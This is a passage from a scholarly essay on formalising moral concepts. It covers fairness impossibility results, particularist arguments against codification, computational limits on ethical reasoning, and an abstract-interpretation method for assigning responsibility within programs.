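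The impossibility results concern exact equality, but in practice a small gap may be tolerable. In the example above, the false positive rates differ by 27 percentage points. If the program were much better, with a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the rates would be 5 and 2 per cent. Bell and colleagues, cited in *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), studied 18 real datasets and found many models that came close to satisfying several incompatible criteria when small differences were allowed.

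Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean-squared error × [P(*A* = *a* | *Y* = 1) − P(*A* = *a* | *Y* = 0)].

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps in average score between people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcome between people with the same score. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If everyone in the two groups of 1,000 gets a score of 0.4, there is no imbalance, but the score is too low for group A and too high for group B. The mean-squared error is 0.24 and the bracket is 0.625 − 0.417, so the budget is 0.05, all of it miscalibration. Halving the error would halve the budget. An intervention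 that leaves accuracy unchanged can only convert one kind of unfairness into the other. In experiments on benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many interventions mostly did this.

They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, which holds for the net total. But the terms can be positive or negative, so a large gap in one direction can cancel a large gap in the other, and a budget of zero doesn't guarantee that anyone is treated well. They acknowledge that this offsetting doesn't imply moral endorsement.

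Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead change the base rates. People who know how an institution will classify them may change their behaviour, by an amount that depends on the stakes, such as the size of a fine. Penn and Patty first equalise the error rates with random adjustments like those of Hardt and colleagues, then set the stakes for each group so that both groups comply at the same rate. With equal base rates, the program satisfies both equal error rates and predictive parity.

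The drawback is that two people with the same classification may face different penalties because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that scale with income, which many people accept. A fine that scaled with race would be much harder to defend. The method also works only where people can choose the outcome. A tax authority can induce more people to file honest returns, but a hospital cannot use incentives to equalise the rate of an inherited disease.

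### Are all the criteria about fairness?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that when two criteria conflict, one of them may not be a requirement of fairness at all. He looks for an obviously fair procedure and checks which criteria it violates.

Everyone gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A program reports the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Room A happens to have twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as expected, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

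| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |

Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, the program satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates the other ten, including equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity. The program makes more mistakes in room B because more of the coins there have nearly even odds of landing heads, but nobody in room B has been wronged. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness, though a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong.

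*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that a coin's label is a fact about that coin, which we could establish by tossing it many times. We can't measure a defendant's risk of reoffending through repeated trials, so programs estimate it from data about people who resemble him. The paper argues that this raises a moral objection that doesn't apply to coins, because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Equal error rates might therefore be necessary for fairness when predictions are based on other people's data, even though they are unnecessary for coins.

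Hedden's second version of the case partly answers this reply. He takes any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and any program whose scores match each person's real probability of it, and then assigns people to rooms at random. The program can again violate the other criteria without wronging anyone because of their room. But this version stipulates that the scores match individual probabilities, and Viganò and colleagues say we usually cannot establish that. The argument does refute the claim that unequal error rates are unfair by definition, but it gives a court little reason to ignore them, since race, unlike a room number, affects the records from which programs learn.

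Calibration has its own difficulties. Hedden imagines unlabelled coins about which we know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A calibrated program must predict from the room alone. He would rather accept this than give up calibration, but if the rooms were races, the program would make predictions about people based only on their race. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, so an example that supports the criterion does not establish it in general.

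The usual argument for calibration is that a score then "means the same thing" for everyone. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that each person belongs to many groups. If ten men and ten women have a score of 0.6, and six of each reoffend, the score is calibrated by sex. But if all five of the younger men reoffend and only one of the five older men does, 0.6 is far too low for the younger men and far too high for the older men.

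*The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart, 2024) works out what each criterion would require if it had to hold for every possible division of the population. Calibration would require perfect prediction, and equal error rates would require that everyone with the same outcome get the same score. Stewart does not think the second ideal is enough for fairness, because a program could meet it by giving all reliable borrowers one score and all defaulters a higher one. Perfect prediction seems to him a better ideal, although deriving it from calibration shows how much that criterion has in common with plain accuracy.

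### Several concepts, or a choice from outside

Dai and Xiao instead recommend measuring all the conflicting criteria and deciding how much inconsistency to accept. They think people mean different things by fairness, that each criterion expresses one of those meanings, and that dropping a criterion to restore consistency excludes the views of people who understand fairness that way. Their advice is sensible for an audit, where a report can list several numbers. But a lender has to set one threshold for each application, so somebody still has to choose which criterion to relax.

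Checking more criteria does not settle whether a program is fair either. Matsui Smola and Smola treat a criterion as comparing the average of some function of people's data across groups. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a program that satisfies any finite list of such criteria violates some other such criterion, even when base rates are equal. For instance, two groups may have the same average income but a different spread of incomes. A verdict of "fair" based on a checklist is therefore not sound in the sense that a compiler's sign analysis is, because one more comparison can overturn it.

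The theorem proves less about fairness than its wording suggests, because it treats every difference between the groups as potential unfairness. In Hedden's example, the two rooms have different coins, so some criterion must fail there too, yet nobody is treated unfairly. Deciding which differences matter requires a moral view about which features justify unequal treatment.

Michele Loi and his co-authors propose a principle of fairness that can be expressed mathematically only after someone has named the features that justify unequal outcomes. Under this principle, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in those features have different statistical prospects depending on their race, sex or other morally arbitrary traits. If actual repayment justifies getting a loan, the principle supports equal chances for everyone who would repay. If need justifies getting medical care, it supports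 equal chances for everyone in equal need.

Even then, a statistic may be the wrong way to express the principle. Sune Holm has argued that equal error rates and similar criteria apply the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Castro and Loi disagree in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, because Broome's principle in this setting concerns each individual's chance of a good, and two groups can have the same average error rate while their members' chances differ widely. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties are the right subject, since they have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. A bail system can use a risk score with equal error rates and still detain poor defendants because they cannot pay, which none of the formulas above takes into account.

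## Arguments that moral concepts cannot be captured in formal terms

Narayanan doubts that fairness lies in an algorithm's statistics. Other critics go further and hold that no formula could capture a moral concept. They may mean that no finite definition matches the concept, or that a definition exists but no machine could apply it in the time available. These claims need different evidence, and they are hard to hold together, because proving that no computer can tell whether a program will do harm requires a definition of harm.

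### The judge who does not follow the score

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice. A program is only one part of such a system, so they regard calling the program itself fair as a category error, which they term an abstraction error. Similarly, an engine can be powerful on a test bench but not punctual, because punctuality also depends on signals, crews and a timetable.

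What we can say about fairness depends on where we draw the boundary of the system we are studying. If we look only at how well a program's predictions match the labels in its data, the question of fairness doesn't arise. If we also look at the data themselves, including each person's group, we can state criteria such as equal error rates. Selbst and colleagues want the boundary to include the people and institutions that use the output as well, and they call leaving them out the framing trap.

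Their main example is a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The score estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date, and a judge then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose the tool flags 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so its selection rates are equal. The judge thinks the tool is too strict, so she releases flagged people whose scores are just over the threshold and detains the other flagged people. If 20 of the 30 flagged people in group A have such scores, but only 5 of the 30 in group B, she detains 10 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B. This happens even though she treats people with the same score alike and the tool works as its makers promised.

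Equal selection rates carry over from the tool to the courtroom as long as the judge overrules the same share of flags in both groups. For example, a judge who ignored one flag in five at random would detain about 24 per cent of each group. Engineers routinely state the conditions under which a component's guarantees hold. A vendor could do the same, and a court could check those conditions against its records. The framing trap is a good reason not to trust a score just because it is labelled "fair", but it doesn't show that we can't define fairness for the court as a whole.

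### Moving the tool, and living with it

Selbst and colleagues describe four more traps. One is the portability trap. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and a module that equalises error rates is as easy to install in a hiring program as in a bail program, but its assumptions may hold in only one of them. A firm that wrongly rejects a résumé ends that applicant's chances, while wrongly accepting one wastes an interview. A court that wrongly flags a defendant may jail someone who would have turned up for trial. Avoiding the framing trap makes a model less portable, since a model that includes one court's judges may not fit the court in the next county.

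Introducing a tool also changes its setting, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. A judge may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and either habit may change with time. At sentencing, the score measures only how dangerous a person is, although the law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and retribution. Judges may neglect the other purposes because they have no score. These effects make a formal model harder to build, because a description of how judges behaved before the tool was introduced may be wrong afterwards. But a model can include such reactions, as Penn and Patty's does for people who respond to how an institution classifies them.

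The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Designers who start from a program and add context piece by piece never ask whether to build it. This criticism of designers is fair, but it has little to do with definitions of fairness. A city could use a good definition of fairness to conclude that it shouldn't buy the program.

### Procedure, context and dispute

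The formalism trap is the one that poses a direct problem for definitions. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable, and that mathematical definitions remove these core parts of the concept.

Fairness is procedural because the same outcome can be fair or unfair depending on how it came about. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. American regulators have a guideline for identifying possible discrimination when one group's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of another's, and researchers have turned it into a formula. In law, though, that comparison is only the first step. The employer may answer that its selection test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker may then show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

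This is a strong argument against definitions based only on outcomes. It is a much weaker argument against formal definitions in general, since a sequence of three questions, with a rule for who must answer each, is easy to write as a program. The difficulty lies in the phrase "business necessity", which a court has to interpret.

Moral concepts are hard to formalise because they depend on context. Selbst and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who points out that we draw distinctions between people all the time and use "discrimination" to mean the wrongful ones. We can identify the wrongful distinctions only if we know the culture. A formal definition can include a variable for context, but someone who knows the society must supply its value.

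The last property, contestability, applies to every formal definition. Laws, court cases and campaigns change what counts as fair, and anyone who fixes one definition in code takes a side, perhaps without any public process. A defender of formalisation can answer that statutes are also fixed texts, which legislatures amend. Philosophers who define fairness in prose take sides too. Contestability therefore doesn't make a formal definition impossible, but it raises political questions about who may change the definition, how soon, and whether the people affected can find out what it is.

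### How wide a boundary?

Selbst and colleagues accept abstraction and recommend drawing its boundary around at least one technical and one social element. They admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, but they give no rule for how much to include.

Some examples suggest that widening the boundary is not always the right repair. Valença and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Justiça Algorítmica*, an early report on an ongoing literature review, object that software engineers treat fairness as an attribute of software, with "fairness bugs" that tests can find. Their example is Uber's app in Rio de Janeiro, which suggested routes through communities controlled by drug traffickers. No fairness metric would detect this danger, because the app was not dividing anything between groups. The app obviously lacked a safety specification, which engineers know how to write.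 The case shows that programs need other moral concepts besides fairness.

Their other example, Genderize, is more troublesome. This service guesses a person's gender from a first name and assumes that everyone is male or female. Comparing its accuracy for men and women wouldn't measure how it treats people who are neither. The fault is in the type of the variable, which has no value for them, just as the observer with three colours had no value for a traffic light that showed red and amber together. Adding judges and institutions to the model wouldn't help. Somebody has to add the missing value, and error rates computed from the existing labels can't be used to detect that it is missing.

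In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) proposes that students ask of every reduction what it preserves and what it loses. Computer scientists often use reductions, which solve a problem by transforming it into another. A company that installs hiring software has in effect claimed that hiring reduces to classification.

### Definitions as measurements

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach offer a way to answer that question in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Social scientists routinely use income to measure socioeconomic status without expecting the two to be the same thing. They ask whether the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated, and valid, meaning that it captures what they intended. Jacobs and Wallach want the same tests for the constructs inside a program, such as risk, and for fairness itself.

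Judging whether a measure is valid requires several kinds of evidence. Suppose a city adopts equal error rates as its measure of fair bail. The measure has poor content validity if it omits part of the concept, such as whether defendants can afford the bail judges set. It has convergent validity if it ranks courts in roughly the same order as other credible measures do. Its consequential validity depends on what happens when people use it, and would be weaker if police started recording fewer arrests to improve the figures.

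Measurement theory offers the best reply to the formalism trap, because it replaces the question of whether a formula captures fairness with questions that can have partial answers. But it gives up the guarantee of a sound abstraction, which never yields a false verdict, because a valid measure is only good enough for a purpose. Validation also needs something to compare the measure with. Makers of early thermometers could all test them in melting ice, but fairness may lack such a shared reference point. Jacobs and Wallach regard it as an essentially contested construct, and think that many disagreements over formulas are about what fairness means. Measurement theory can make those disagreements explicit, but it can't settle them.

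### Can a good person's judgement be written down?

An older philosophical argument would apply even to a definition with the widest boundary. A concept is codifiable if someone could write down its correct use as a finite set of rules. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) denied that virtue is codifiable. He thought a good person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", not by applying universal principles.

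The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives an effective reply. A fluent speaker sees that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting any rule, yet grammar may still have rules. We can't infer from how moral knowledge feels to the person who has it whether somebody else could codify it.

McDowell also drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that no rule fixes its own application. A pupil who has learned to add two might continue differently after 1,000 and insist that the rule required it. If that shows that moral competence can't consist in following rules, it shows the same about arithmetic. Adding machines work anyway, because people agree on what counts as adding two. Wittgenstein's point therefore applies to all formalisation and gives no special reason to worry about formalising morals. It does suggest that a formal definition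 depends on agreement among the people who use it, and for moral concepts we would have to check whether they agree.

Jonathan Dancy is the most radical opponent of moral principles. His view, particularism, holds that moral thought doesn't depend on them. His main argument is holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, a remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, and it is no reason if the audience is unreceptive. It is a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre.

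Holism is plausible, but it doesn't imply that reasons resist formal treatment. We can write:

*reason to speak* = 1 if *funny* = 1, *offensive* = 0 and *receptive audience* = 1, and otherwise 0.

The rule is finite, and the effect of *funny* depends on the other variables, as holism requires. Several philosophers have made this reply, adding that Kant, who firmly believed in principles, arguably gave happiness the same variable role by counting it as a reason only when its pursuit was consistent with the moral law. Dancy answers that if reasons behave holistically, any principle that happened to fit them would be a "cosmic accident". That may matter to a moral theorist, but an engineer could accept an accidental fit if it were reliable.

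The formula would fail if the list of complicating factors never ended. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give a series of reversals like the one about the driver and the failed brakes. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right once we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again once we learn that many more people died as a result. Nobody has shown that such a series must stop after some fixed number of steps, or that it cannot stop.

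Most people in this debate accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It follows that a complete table exists in principle, listing every possible situation with its correct verdict. Even those who defend moral principles don't count this table as a principle, because it would be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail and useless as an explanation. Codifying a moral concept means finding something much shorter that gives the same verdicts.

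Dancy's critics argue that a wise person copes with a wide range of new situations, which seems possible only if a finite number of considerations combine in regular ways. Particularists reply that the critics exaggerate how wise people are, since even good judges may fail in entirely new circumstances. Selim Berker raises a different objection to particularism, arguing that if no finite function leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict, it becomes unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

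Another response is to give up exceptionless rules but keep the formal reasoning. Logicians have exact systems for defaults, which are conclusions that hold unless something defeats them. From "Tweety is a bird" we may infer that Tweety flies, and when we learn that Tweety is a penguin we withdraw the inference. "Lying is wrong" could work the same way, with exceptions for lying to a murderer at the door or playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. Particularists who reject exceptionless principles can therefore still accept much formal reasoning. But a program that reasons with defaults may have to withdraw its verdicts when it receives new information, which never happens with a sound abstraction. The program can use the moral concept, but its verdicts lack the guarantee that makes people trust a circuit.

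More cautious particularists allow that some principles may be true and deny only that moral thought needs them. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not require. A machine isn't a morally sensitive person and might need them, though the same entry warns that they can lead their users into error.

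### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Calling an act cruel both condemns and describes it, whereas calling it wrong only condemns it. Philosophers call concepts like cruelty thick, and they usually include courage, generosity and fairness among them. McDowell argued in 1981 that the things a thick concept covers may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without sharing the evaluative outlook, an idea known as shapelessness. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducibly thick must accept shapelessness, and with it holism and particularism.

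If cruel acts are shapeless, no set of observables such as blows, injuries and screams picks out exactly the cruel ones. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of this idea. On the weak reading, the meaning of "cruel" does not include a neutral description of cruel acts. Someone might still discover such a description, as chemists discovered the composition of water even though it was not part of the word's meaning. On the strong reading, no neutral similarity unites cruel acts, so no amount of investigation would find one.

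Only the strong reading of shapelessness would rule out a formal definition, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for that reading in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen adds that shapelessness, if it exists, is probably not unique to morality. There may also be no way to say in non-psychological terms what all pains have in common, or what all beliefs do.

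The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* doubts that moral concepts have definitions, partly because probability, truth and knowledge have resisted definition despite lifetimes of work. But probability also supports the other side, because statisticians calculate with a few shared axioms even though philosophers still dispute what a probability is. A moral concept could perhaps become usable in the same way if people agreed on axioms for it. The fairness theorems make such agreement look difficult, since several attractive conditions conflict and each has defenders.

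### Patterns that people can learn

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think moral concepts must have a shape, because people learn them. Tsu (2012) sets out their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* to argue against it. A child meets a limited number of wrong acts and then classifies new ones, which she couldn't do by memorising every case. So wrong acts must have something in common that she can recognise. Wrong acts, like games, may share only the property of having *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to ordinary argument. We ask people who oppose contraception as unnatural why they don't oppose spectacles, and the question makes sense only if moral words follow the facts in some regular way.

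Tsu objects that nobody has produced the common property even for "game". People may not need one to use the word. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, subjects took longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples instead of checking for a shared feature. The word "jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. We could say that all jade has the property of being one or the other, but Tsu thinks this too trivial to count as a shape. He also describes a grown man in bright costume who dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. An outsider might watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common, and still not understand why anyone called them pious.

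This is a reasonable defence of particularism, and most of it is encouraging for somebody who wants to build a machine. A program can measure how close a new case is to typical ones, and "jadeite or nephrite" is an adequate definition for a customs office. The example of the dancing son is harder, because the outsider lacks familiarity with a way of life. More examples of dancing wouldn't supply that familiarity, though a much wider acquaintance with the society might.

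However, Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not shown all that codifiers need. Human competence is evidence that a finite brain with some decades of experience can apply a moral concept, but not that anyone could write the concept down in a form that other people could read and check. A learned pattern could be as complicated as the brain that learned it.

### Principles defined by cases

Bruce McLaren's *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003) describes SIROCCO, a program that draws on the published opinions of an ethics board for American engineers. The board cites provisions of a professional code and its own earlier decisions. A provision such as the duty to put public safety first is too abstract for a program to apply directly, so instead of writing definitions, McLaren used the cases in which the board had applied each provision and the facts that mattered in those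 cases.

Suppose an engineer who has promised a client confidentiality finds that the client's building is unsafe. SIROCCO would look for earlier cases with a similar conflict and suggest relevant provisions and precedents, but a person would still make the decision.

This handles contestability rather well, since each new opinion adjusts the meaning of a principle without anyone rewriting a rule. It also fits the particularists' emphasis on single cases. But the program needs a measure of similarity, and somebody has to encode the facts of each case. If the encoder leaves out whether tenants were living in a building, the program can't distinguish an empty building from a full one. Individual fairness had the same difficulty with its measure of distance between people.

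Anderson and Anderson start with cases on which people generally agree, identify the relevant features and duties, and derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict. An engineer can inspect such a principle, which is an advantage over a library of precedents. But Anderson and Anderson must again assume that a finite rule covers new cases, including those on which people don't agree.

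### Categories that cannot be varied alone

Counterfactual fairness, a causal definition of fairness, requires the modeller to change a person's group. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020) that this operation may make no sense for a social category such as sex or race.

A causal diagram of university admissions might have one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission. The diagram treats sex as separate from its effects, so that we can alter it and see how they change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that a social category partly consists of what the diagram lists as effects. Being a woman in a given society partly means being expected to study certain subjects and do certain work. If we take all of that away, only a biological trait or a mark on a form remains, which isn't what anti-discrimination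 law is concerned with.

Cholesterol is a simpler example of the same structure. A person's total cholesterol is a sum of parts, including LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which doesn't. The total can't change unless a part does, so "what would happen if her total were 20 points higher?" has no answer until we say which part changed. In the earlier example of test marks, one modeller explained a ten-point gap by the poor funding of one group's schools. If attending such schools is part of being a member of that group, "the same applicant in the other group" is ambiguous in the same way.

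Modellers can respond by varying something narrower. Researchers who send employers identical résumés under different names change only the name and learn how employers react to it. A modeller can likewise ask what would happen if a school had more money. Both questions are well defined, but answering them does not by itself show which differences in treatment are wrong. Kohler-Hausmann holds that we can't recognise discrimination without cultural knowledge of the categories and moral criticism of how they operate.

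The objection seriously weakens definitions that require us to switch a person's race or sex. It doesn't affect the structural-equation models of responsibility in which Suzy's throw breaks a bottle, because the throw and the breaking are separate events. It doesn't affect group statistics either, because they never alter anyone's category, but somebody still has to decide who belongs to which group. Valença and de Souza Santos cite research which found that fairness studies often use simplified racial categories and seldom explain why.

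### Definable but too slow to compute

Even if all these objections failed and we agreed on a definition of the right act, a machine might still be unable to find that act. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the problem with a salad bar. You can choose every ingredient you like by looking at each one once, but ingredients that taste good separately may taste horrible together. If combinations matter, *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads. Thirty ingredients make over a billion salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one a second. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years.

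A charity choosing among 30 projects that help or hinder each other has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations to consider. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if it grows faster, as 2ⁿ does. Many problems of choice are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems are intractable. Stenseke finds intractable problems in consequentialist, rule-based and virtue-based ethics, which arise from combining plans, inferring causes, accounting for other agents' strategies and learning. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

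That conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect". The results are about finding the best possible answer in the worst case, which people don't do either. Few people would say a charity acts wrongly because it failed to compare a billion combinations of projects. Real problems also have structure, and if each project affects only a few others, much faster methods may work.

A problem is undecidable when no algorithm can solve every instance of it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this of the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. The proof extends to harm. If a program does no harm by itself, adding a harmful instruction at the end creates a new program that does harm exactly if the original one finishes. A general test for harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. Alfonseca and colleagues argued along these lines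 in 2021 that humans can't guarantee control over an arbitrary intelligent machine. Rice's theorem, a broader result, shows that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits of machines such as being intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine is moral isn't necessarily impossible. He adds that proofs may well be available for particular systems and traits, such as letting people switch the machine off.

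The second point matters more in practice. Undecidability rules out a test that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a hospital only needs a proof about the program it is going to install. Dougherty is right that a vendor who promises to verify arbitrary programs is making a false claim. The theorem does not rule out a checker that may also return "unknown", and the hospital can refuse any program the checker fails to approve, as compilers have done for decades.

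### Breadth against depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, study what a moral agent should do when it can't compute everything. They represent a situation as a network of people and the influences between them. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people and links that the agent represents separately. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead it looks. In their simplified model, thinking costs

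α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ,

which has to stay within a budget. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 120, an agent that represents 10 elements can look 11 steps ahead. With 20 elements it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2.

The worked example is a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but leave resentment that fades slowly. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Higher scores are better.

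| Steps considered | Extremists only | Connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, which makes the long-run outcome about 0.32 worse. Too little breadth can do the same damage, because a moderator that groups the connector with the extremists must treat all three alike and so cannot choose the better option.

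Kanwal and colleagues can quantify the error because they fixed the welfare function beforehand. If a concept is defined but would take too much computation to apply exactly, we can approximate it and estimate how far we fall short. We can't do this for a concept that nobody can define. For example, people who disagree about what fairness is also disagree about whether an approximation has come closer to it.

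The paper then treats ethical theories as ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarians consider many people. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider few people in depth, and virtue ethicists rely on trained habits and do not look ahead. Kanwal and colleagues call these sketches caricatures, and allow that people may also disagree about welfare itself. Even so, they judge every strategy by its distance from one ideal, a sum of welfare over time in which later welfare counts for less. A contractualist has no reason to accept that ideal. Suppose one policy gives four people 10, 10, 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives each of them 6. The first policy has the higher sum, 31 to 24. A contractualist who attends to the worst-off person's objection prefers the second, and would still prefer it if she had more computing power.

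## Proofs about programs: who is responsible, and is the outcome fair

Programs are unusually good for testing formal moral definitions because a program's code fixes every way it can run, so everyone can agree on the concrete level. Compilers use abstract interpretation and related methods to prove facts about numbers. Computer scientists have applied the same methods to two moral questions: who is responsible for what a program does, and whether a person's age, sex or race can change its decision.

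### The choice that settles the outcome

In *Responsibility Analysis by Abstract Interpretation* (2019), Deng and Cousot proposed a way to determine, before a program is used, which of the parties supplying its inputs controls a given outcome. A security administrator could then change the parties' permissions, which is the only remedy because Deng and Cousot treat the code as fixed.

Their main example is a program that guards a secret file. Two administrators, whom we can call Ann and Ben, each enter 1 to approve a request or 0 to reject it, and Ann answers first. A third input comes from the system settings and is 1 for permission to read or 2 for permission to read and write. The variable *apv* starts at 1 and becomes 0 if either administrator rejects. The program multiplies *apv* by the third input and opens the file only if the result is at least 1. The question is who is responsible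 when the file stays shut.

The analysis has four steps.

1. List every possible execution as a trace, which is the sequence of events from start to finish. Three inputs with two values each give eight traces.
2. Define the behaviour of interest as a set of complete traces. "Read failure" is the set of six traces in which Ann or Ben rejects.
3. For each unfinished trace, work out what an observer can already be sure of. If the observer can't tell several traces apart, a claim counts as certain only if it holds for all of them.
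4. Find the event that first makes the observer sure of the behaviour.

Write O(*t*) for the narrowest behaviour that the observer can be sure of after the unfinished trace *t*. If we split a trace into a history *H*, a single event *R* and whatever follows, then *R* is responsible for the behaviour *B* when

O(*HR*) ⊆ *B*, but O(*H*) ⊈ *B*.

For an observer who sees everything, this also guarantees that *R* could have been otherwise. If the history *H* had forced *R*, *H* alone would have made *B* certain. The line that multiplies *apv* by the setting can therefore never be responsible, because other people's choices fix its result.

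If Ann rejects, failure is immediately certain, and she alone is responsible whatever Ben does. If Ann approves and Ben rejects, Ben is responsible. The third input can neither cause nor prevent a failure, but it is responsible for the granting of write access when both administrators approve and the setting is 2.

### A different verdict from the causal model

A structural-equation model gives a different answer when both administrators reject. Deng and Cousot compare their definition with the earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's test, which lets us change other variables to see whether an event could have been decisive. Under that version, each rejection is an actual cause, because it would have decided the outcome if the other administrator had approved. *apv* = 0 and the final product of 0 are also actual causes, although nobody chose either. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility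 would be 1/2 each for Ann and Ben. Under the later version, which holds other variables at their actual values, the two rejections are a cause only when taken together.

Deng and Cousot say the difference arises because the causal model leaves out the order of events and who was free to choose. A modeller can restore the order by adding variables that record whose rejection set *apv* to 0, just as extra variables can record whose rock hit the bottle. Deng and Cousot think it simpler to keep the order from the start.

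Their definition works well for setting permissions. Over all eight traces, it identifies both Ann and Ben as able to block access, so if neither should have that power, the security administrator knows to remove it from both. It gives much stranger results when applied to a single case. Suppose Ann and Ben both reject a request out of spite, without knowing what the other has done. Under the definition, Ann is wholly responsible and Ben not at all, only because the programmer put her line first. If eleven people vote in turn and all vote yes, the sixth voter is solely responsible for the result, whereas Chockler and Halpern would give each voter a responsibility of 1/6.

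Deng and Cousot say they tested their definition on every example in Halpern and Pearl's work and it handled them well. I doubt this can hold without some care in deciding who counts as free.

Suppose Billy throws his rock whenever Suzy doesn't, and neither ever misses. If Billy's throw is a choice, there is a trace in which neither child throws, so Suzy's throw is responsible for the broken bottle. If an equation fixes what Billy does, as in the causal model, the bottle breaks in every trace, so no event can be the first to guarantee it. Nobody is responsible, although Suzy's throw is still an actual cause.

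The same gap exists for faulty software. Deng and Cousot acknowledge that if a program leaks private information in every execution, their analysis identifies nobody as responsible, unless launching the program counts as an event. The analysis can't identify the programmer because it takes the code as given. Grodzinsky and colleagues argued that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility for what a program does, but this model doesn't include the designer.

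A second example, a bank withdrawal, shows that responsibility can depend on which inputs a program permits. The program reads a balance from a database, takes a positive amount from the customer and subtracts it. If the balance is already 0, any withdrawal will make it negative, so the database entry, not the customer who asks for 1,000, is responsible for the overdraft. Deng and Cousot would then analyse the earlier transactions that emptied the account. If the program also accepted a withdrawal of 0, the customer could have avoided the overdraft and would be responsible for it instead. In the published program, a one-word comment beside the input line specifies that the amount must be positive.

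### What the observer knows

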